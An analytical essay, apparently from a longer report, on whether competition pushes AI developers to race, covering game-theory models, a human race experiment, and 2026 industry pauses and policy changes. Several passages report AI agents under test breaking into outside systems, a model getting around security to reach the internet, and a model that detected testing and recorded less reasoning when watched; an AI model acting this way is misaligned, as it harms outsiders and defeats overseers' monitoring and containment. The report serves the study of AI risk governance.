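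Slow news can remove the ceiling. If the unit of time is a year, stopping together at once is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, while racing for ever is worth about 1.2 times. Even so, both firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing in this example, so news would have to be extraordinarily slow to keep such a race going between two firms that each knew the other was rational.

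The results are worse when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, and with too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news can also do harm, because a firm may then keep racing until it sees proof that its rival has stopped, instead of stopping at the same time. In the example, if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, that agreement no longer holds, and neither firm dares to stop first. When news is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A half-effective inspection system could therefore be worse than a very poor one, at least for a halt that companies could never reverse. Companies that were pacing could speed up again after a betrayal, so they would risk less by going first.

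### Two reasons to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how much racing speeds companies up. In the model, three identical companies go through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. It spends another 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

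Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month, so companies reach each dangerous level of capability knowing more. Let *V* be the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. A racing company accepts the extra month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total future value. Under a common rule, the companies accept the month if *V* ≥ *r*.

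In Gan's example, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a company: 0.25% because the money comes sooner and 2.5% because its odds of winning improve. The company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two-thirds falls on its two rivals. It will therefore accept a month of delay only if the delay removes three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A delay that did this would bring a 75% risk of catastrophe down to roughly 73%. When a common rule delays all three companies together, none gains on the others and all the danger counts, so a month's delay is worthwhile even if it removes only 0.25%.

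The difference has a large effect on how fast the companies go:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

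(The 37 months comes from putting the 3.1% share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Companies have two separate reasons to hurry. They want to win the prize, and they ignore the danger their speed creates for their rivals, which is the hazard externality. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, about 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the contest after the externality supplies only 39% of that improvement. The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples whatever a company gains from speed. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the improvement to removing the contest.

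That share depends on how dangerous the technology is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44% and the externality becomes the larger cause. The distinction matters for policy because a government could weaken the contest, for example by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model, without making any company responsible for the danger it creates.

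Adding companies raises the risk in Gan's model. It is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five, because they then put all the computing power they can into capability. These figures assume that the total danger at any given pace stays the same as companies join. If each new company instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

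### One company, shared findings and the Accord

If one of Gan's three companies slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that all three could achieve together. Rivals may slow down or speed up in response to a small amount of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each company would be worth anyway.

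Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise by all three would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep a similar promise because they can retaliate if one of them breaks it. The companies in Gan's model fix one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot react to cheating. His pessimism about voluntary promises therefore comes partly from leaving out retaliation, which might enforce them.

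His most surprising result is that the companies would slow to the common-rule pace without a rule if they all published each advance in capability as soon as they made it. Both reasons to hurry would be gone. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Every company's research would also push all the others forward, and each would face all of the danger that its own work created. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, letting rivals know how far ahead a company is made the race more dangerous, but publishing every advance goes further because it gives the lead away.

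Real open releases fall well short of this. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and either practice brings back part of the contest. Meta's open models help other developers, but releasing a finished model does not share the work on the next one. Gan also does not consider that published findings would reach foreign companies and anyone who wanted to misuse them.

In the same model, the White House Accord does not slow the race, since it calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. It could still make the race safer. If the audits led every company to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, all that would be left. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk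 would be about 4%.

This result depends heavily on how Gan represents the Accord. In his model, audits can affect speed only by changing how much safety work companies do or how productive that work is. In practice, a bad audit might also persuade a board to delay a model, or frighten away customers. Gan acknowledges that his model cannot show how well the monitoring would work. His calculation is better evidence that audits leave the incentive to race in place than that the Accord won't affect how fast anyone moves.

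### Where the 18 months comes from

Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75% risk are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability, then adjusts the value of a head start until three racing companies would choose that share. Only the figures for the other cases, including the 69 months and the 6%, are results of the model. They show how much slower the takeoff would be under a common rule if the scenario were right.

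Some of the conclusions hold up when the inputs change. If the racing takeoff lasts 36 months, a common rule stretches it to 84 months, and the risk still falls from 75% to 4%. Others are fragile. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of a head start makes companies settle on a 50% share, and Gan's method of fitting the model fails.

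The model's most important assumption is that extra time makes AI safer. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project. At this rate, a year of safety work removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow at all, whether they were racing or bound by a common rule. The 69-month figure therefore depends on safety researchers being able to make use of extra time.

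Gan's common rule sets the pace that suits the companies best. His hazard externality covers only the danger that each company creates for its two competitors. Counting the lives of the public would favour an even slower pace, and counting what customers gain from better AI would favour a faster one. The model does not show which effect is larger.

### What the models agree on and what they assume

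In all of these models, companies can fully understand the danger and still race. A company's sincere call for a slowdown is therefore no reason to expect it to slow down alone.

Danger rises with the number of competitors in the models of Armstrong, Han and Gan and their colleagues, while Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. This result complicates the argument for having more AI companies so that no single one becomes too powerful. But the models measure only the risk of disaster, and a world with two AI companies might reduce that risk and still be worse in other ways.

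Fudenberg and Koh also agree with Han and colleagues that the companies' problem depends on the size of the danger. If the danger is small, the companies race and are content to. If it is very large, they have their own reasons to be careful. In between, they could all do better by holding back but may fail to. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe are therefore likely to disagree about whether a common rule is necessary, even if they accept the same model.

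None of the models measures how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety work, or how much danger a month's delay removes. They also provide no evidence that arriving first is as valuable as they assume. The near-simultaneous releases and matching prices of November 2026 do not suggest that a short head start gives a developer much of an advantage. The reward for building the first superintelligence might be quite different, but nobody has observed that market yet.

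The models also assume that companies care only about money. Executives who feared for their own lives would go more slowly than the models predict, and those who shared Amodei's hopes for medicine might go faster.

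## Whether competition has made developers less careful

Formal models can show how competition might make a company careless, but not whether it has. Han, whose team modelled how carelessness spreads by imitation, has since helped test a similar race with human participants. The companies' record since 2023 is more direct evidence but harder to interpret.

### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired paid volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned points each round.

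| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, or shared them if the players were level. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

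Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, putting them on record before collecting the data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups played unsafe almost equally often. The 10% group played unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group only after seeing the first results.

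The scoring may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and one player always plays safe. The other can win by playing unsafe just once, which carries only a 10% risk of losing everything even at the 90% maximum. Taking that risk is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for sharing the prize after nine safe rounds. At the 60% maximum it is worth about 103, so a little unsafe play was attractive in both groups. But people played unsafe in more than half of the early rounds, and at that rate the higher maximum should have worried them more.

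The rival's previous move did predict unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, meaning that they looked for patterns after they had the data. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). A player with an even chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have roughly a 65% chance after an unsafe one. In the statistical model the researchers had specified in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and that estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

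The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. But this result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis excludes players' first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do it again.

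The experiment suggests that people in a race respond to a rival's carelessness with carelessness of their own. But every participant had a rival, so it can't show how careful they would have been alone, which is the comparison behind the complaint about AI developers. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who were losing risked little by being reckless, whereas a real company that comes second can still cause a disaster. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to weigh their own gain against a stranger's safety.

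Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. The paper does report its failed predictions prominently, which is some reassurance that the funding did not shape the results.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models played the game instead of people. Over the first five rounds, the human players had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

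These results do not reliably rank how responsible the models are, because a model can make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story.

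The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally played unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the prompt gave its company a strongly risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, to 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Unsafe play also did not rise steadily as the number of players grew. These results make language models a poor substitute for evidence about how companies behave.

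### The chatbots of early 2023

A better test would compare the same company with and without a serious rival, and Google's case comes close. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but had let only limited groups of outsiders try it by the time ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting that December, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. Yet Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

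Microsoft launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

Both launches went badly in public. Google's advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, since long ones seemed to trigger the strange behaviour.

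Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" during testing, and that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. The manager replied that she had reported the risks to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

The dates and Nadella's remark make it hard to doubt that competition brought Google's launch forward. Google had the technology for well over a year without offering it to the general public, then released it within four months of a rival's success. It is less clear whether competition made Google less careful about harm. It may have held back earlier mostly to avoid embarrassment or to protect its search advertising business. ChatGPT had also shown Google that millions of people liked a chatbot that was often wrong. A company with no rivals might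 have learned the same thing from a successful trial of its own, though probably not as quickly.

The harm was also small, and users found faults that Microsoft then fixed. The episode is good evidence that a rival can hurry a cautious company, but much weaker evidence about what the same company would do if it thought a model could kill people.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that they now had days. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of an article from the technology site ZDNET, says the newspaper spoke to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who said "It's reckless" and thought the company should have been getting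 more cautious.

OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The following week, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. The company said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives".

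This is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint. If software can run in two days the tests that once took people two months, finishing early loses nothing. A model that differs only slightly from the last one may also need less testing. But some faults appear only after a person spends weeks trying to provoke them, and automation doesn't help much with faults nobody has thought of. So the number of days alone can't show whether OpenAI became less careful. It would help to know what testers used to find in the later weeks, and whether they could still find it in the shorter time.

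More time does not guarantee a better result. The Financial Times (2023) reported that the human rights researcher Roya Pakzad, one of GPT-4's early testers, found that it repeated crude stereotypes about marginalised groups, even in its later versions. OpenAI had months to address the problem but released the model with some of it remaining.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 comes closer to showing haste. Futurism summarises a Washington Post report in which members of OpenAI's safety team described pressure to rush their tests to meet the launch date. One person told the newspaper that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

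The automation argument is weaker here, because the complaint came from the people running the tests and concerned a fixed deadline. OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to announce it before Google's event. If these accounts are right, competition shortened the safety work on at least one model. But the accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances, and no outsider has shown that a longer test would have changed the decision to launch.

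The motive is more of an inference with the 2025 report. City AM connects the shorter tests with OpenAI's efforts to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI had a clearer lead when it tested GPT-4, which fits the theory that a company can be more cautious when it is comfortably ahead. But a company without rivals would also want to automate slow and expensive work.

### A rule for careless rivals

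In April 2025 OpenAI also wrote competition into its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards it must have before releasing a dangerous model. The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

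Under a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

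There is a sensible case for this. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to give them protects few people and may get in the way of legitimate scientists.

Such a rule could weaken safeguards across the industry if every developer had one. For example, five developers might all start at 80 on a scale of safeguards from 0 to 100, until one of them releases a model at 40. The third condition would then let each of the others drop to 41, because they need only do better than the least careful company. The first condition is supposed to prevent this, but each developer would judge it alone and could truthfully say that it was adding little to the existing danger, even though the four together might add a lot.

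Because OpenAI wrote the clause itself, it is strong evidence that the company expects competition to affect its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the company has lowered any. OpenAI would also have to announce a change made under the clause, which would make it more visible than a quiet cut in testing time. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework and applying tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

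Competition does not explain every loosened rule. The same update removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. That reasoning is debatable, but it has nothing to do with what Google or Anthropic was doing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

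Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included what GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment.

In an interview with TIME, quoted by Futurism, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the reason for dropping the promise to stop. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The founders originally used this argument to justify staying at the frontier.

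Anthropic says that it weakened a safety commitment because of what its competitors might do, so this case, unlike the reports about testing, requires no guesswork about motive. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, being forced to choose between pausing and falling behind, "has not yet arisen", though it looks likely enough to prepare for.

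Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. The company had found the old danger levels hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The American government had become less interested in safety rules. Some protections that the old policy implied might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable foreign intelligence services as "currently not possible".

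If a protection is impossible, promising to stop until it exists means stopping for a very long time. Anthropic could have kept the promise and tried to persuade others to join it. Instead, it changed the policy before its models reached the levels at which the promise would have mattered most. A supporter can call that honest, since it gave everyone notice. A critic can answer that a safety pledge matters mainly when it becomes hard to keep, and that Anthropic withdrew this one just before that point.

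People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether an earlier description of such policies had implied that a company would pause even if its rivals did not. The description mentioned delaying development "if needed", without adding that others would have to delay too. One commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unwritten exception for cases where rivals kept going.

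The new policy does include some promises that depend on other companies. Anthropic commits to following its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Like the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a promise gives rivals some reason to be careful too, if Anthropic can tell what they are doing.

The change gave Anthropic more freedom to continue developing a dangerous model, but the company kept the protections it had introduced in May 2025 against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to tell the public more, through a published roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

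### Whether haste caused the incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into outsiders' computer systems. These incidents show that the companies' precautions were inadequate. Showing that competition was responsible would require knowing why they were inadequate, and in particular whether anyone skipped or shortened a check to save time.

OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to having misjudged its own models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the models had improved quickly at cybersecurity tasks, and the incident made the company realise that its safety assumptions were not strong enough. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident had shown why it should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a program to an isolated part of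 a computer system). This explanation describes an ordinary engineering error and does not mention a deadline or a rival.

A company has good reasons not to blame its own haste, particularly when it may face lawsuits. There is also some evidence in OpenAI's repairs after the incident, which isolated its research systems more thoroughly, cut whole groups of machines off from the internet, and extended monitoring to all internal uses of models with access to tools. Isolating machines is an old security technique that OpenAI could have used more widely before July. It may have thought the extra protection unnecessary, a mistake that a company with no competitors could also make, or it may have known that the work would slow its research. Only the second explanation would support the charge that OpenAI was racing, and emails or minutes from before the incident would be better evidence for it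 than anything the company wrote afterwards.

The two explanations can overlap. If models improve so quickly that last year's precautions no longer work, a company that keeps training while it finds this out is taking a risk by moving fast, even if it runs every scheduled test. OpenAI now accepts that its new requirements slow its releases, and it has delayed or held back some models since the summer. This shows there was a trade-off between speed and safety, but not that its managers recognised it in advance.

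### More safety work, and more to make safe

AI developers do much more safety work than they did in 2022, which complicates the claim that competition has made them careless. None of the leading developers had a published policy on catastrophic risk before 2023. Anthropic built software that checks what users ask and what its models answer, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a February 2025 account of its work, written for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed strict access controls, tests in which its own staff and outsiders tried to break into its systems, and payments to people who reported security flaws.

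Competition may have made developers more careful. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, which is what Amodei means by a race to the top. The timing supports this, but the British government was also asking companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Since then California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some of this work by law, and companies that do it for that reason might do less if the requirements were relaxed. OpenAI published a separate governance document in May 2026 to explain how its practices matched the new legal requirements.

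By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself resigned from the company (Fortune, 2024). He described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI paid more attention to products, rather than a coordinated protest. Some of those who left went to work on safety at Anthropic, including Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, so the industry as a whole lost fewer safety staff than OpenAI did.

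Even a large increase in safety work may not stop risk from rising. If a company triples its safety research while its models become ten times as dangerous, it is still less safe than before. Nobody can measure danger precisely enough to make this comparison for a real company, but Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk show how safety work can fail to keep up. Quick tests no longer settled whether a model was dangerous, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. Although it was testing more thoroughly than it had in 2023, its answers were coming too late, because more powerful models are already available by the time such a study is finished.

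## What happens when one developer slows down

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons in the second half of 2026. Developers usually give two reasons for not slowing down alone. They say it would harm them too much, and that it would achieve nothing because somebody else would take their place. A company might survive a delay comfortably without having made anyone safer, so each reason needs its own evidence.

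### What stopped, and for how long

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
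| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version came out on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; no date for releases |

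OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that usually follows pretraining, after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Path to Astra*, the company's own account, its largest run could go ahead on 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra, a model that was extremely good at hacking.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls the August pause expensive and admirable but is unhappy with how it ended. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but researchers who tested Astra told the company they still could not establish whether the model was safe. They found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading. OpenAI released the model anyway, but restricted its strongest hacking abilities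 to a small group.

Anthropic described its summer pauses in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models broke into three organisations during tests.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it came after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet. OpenAI kept selling the models it had already released, but it abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model had done worse in safety tests than its predecessor. Seven weeks later OpenAI launched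 Astra 6.2.

All these stops came after a company's own models had misbehaved. They were more like a factory switching off a machine that has injured someone than a sacrifice for the good of the industry, and the companies would probably have done the same without competitors. But they do show that a frontier developer can interrupt its most valuable work for weeks when it has a strong enough reason of its own.

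Anthropic's November delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. He has moved the start of pretraining from November to January and may postpone it again. Meanwhile, according to Mathur, more than 100 employees are joining the dozens already moved to safety and security work, and Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters, which protect the public from misuse of a stolen model. The clusters also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so a purely selfish company might accept some of the same delay.

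Anthropic still sells its existing models, including a flagship it released three weeks before the announcement, and can still use them for research. Pretraining is also only one source of progress. OpenAI published measurements of its own pretraining in November, and thezvi concludes from them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. A developer that postpones pretraining can therefore keep improving the models it has, although Anthropic has also taken some of its staff off reinforcement learning.

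A six-week pause also offsets only part of Anthropic's speedup over the past year. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To return to the earlier pace, Anthropic would have to stop for about 26 weeks a year.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither phrase comes with a figure. Both companies want rules that would impose the same burden on their rivals, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

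Google did not wait for OpenAI. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Neon came out twelve days before Anthropic announced its delay, though people have contrasted the two. Large models also take months to prepare, so Google would probably have released these whatever OpenAI did. The launches show that a rival carried on at its own speed, which is what developers say they fear, but they do not show that it sped up to exploit the gap.

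By the middle of November, OpenAI had lost several weeks to two pauses and had shelved a model. Its new flagship still tied with the best of its rivals on the usual measure, the capability index that thezvi reported. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses, but it did not fall behind on that index, contrary to what the argument against slowing down unilaterally predicts.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies choose delays they can withstand. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a gap in line with Amodei's estimate, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead, and a six-month delay would put it three months behind. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares, which made a short delay easier to bear.

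Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what slowing down costs the company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the company had been worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 11 days earlier, and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion during a general fall in AI shares. Newly listed shares this volatile can rise that much in a day for many reasons, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The number of customers lost over several months would be a better measure, but the delay is too recent for that.

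Rivals have so far copied openness more readily than delay. In September, soon after Amodei announced that Anthropic would have embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with an employee's access, Altman promised to match them. OpenAI responded to the November delay within hours by proposing shared limits, but it announced no new delay of its own. thezvi writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three companies produced only about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would, and nothing in the events of 2026 suggests that rivals would voluntarily make up the difference.

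### Amodei's two plans

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that their models had broken into outsiders' systems during tests, but nothing like the proposed pause happened, and each company decided for itself what to do.

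The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it when he used the phrase in September. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

In September, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, committed the company to only one step it would take alone, which was to let outside evaluators observe it. The evaluators would have desks, passes and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrassed it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that every step that would slow anyone down depended on other people.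 By November, Amodei had gone further and delayed a model without waiting for anyone else.

His second essay outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. A regulator could block either step, as well as a public release. Rules that apply before release matter because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, where a law covering only products on sale would have had no effect. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued.

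The most novel part would require a developer that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

The rule limits how often one AI model can be used to build the next. Suppose AI becomes so good at research that each model can build a better one in a day. Without a wait, there could be hundreds of generations in a year. A 14-day wait would limit that to about 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to between four and six. People would have some time to examine each model before it helped build its successor. As long as human work still accounts for most of the time between models, the rule would slow developers much less, because they could keep using the old model during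 the wait.

A developer could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to make a model "much more capable". Embedded evaluators might notice, but somebody would have to decide how much improvement triggers the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says much about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That objection applies less to a fixed wait than to a power to block models, because the wait ends automatically unless the agency extends it.

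Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which would not apply if they paused too. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely, would still apply. In January he had said he would prefer a pause that everyone joined. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he still would, which is fair because other developers need to know what he would agree to.

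### OpenAI's moving ceiling

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a limit to how capable AI may become, and to raise that limit as safety improves. Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it shared human values. The limit could also rise as people's own abilities grew.

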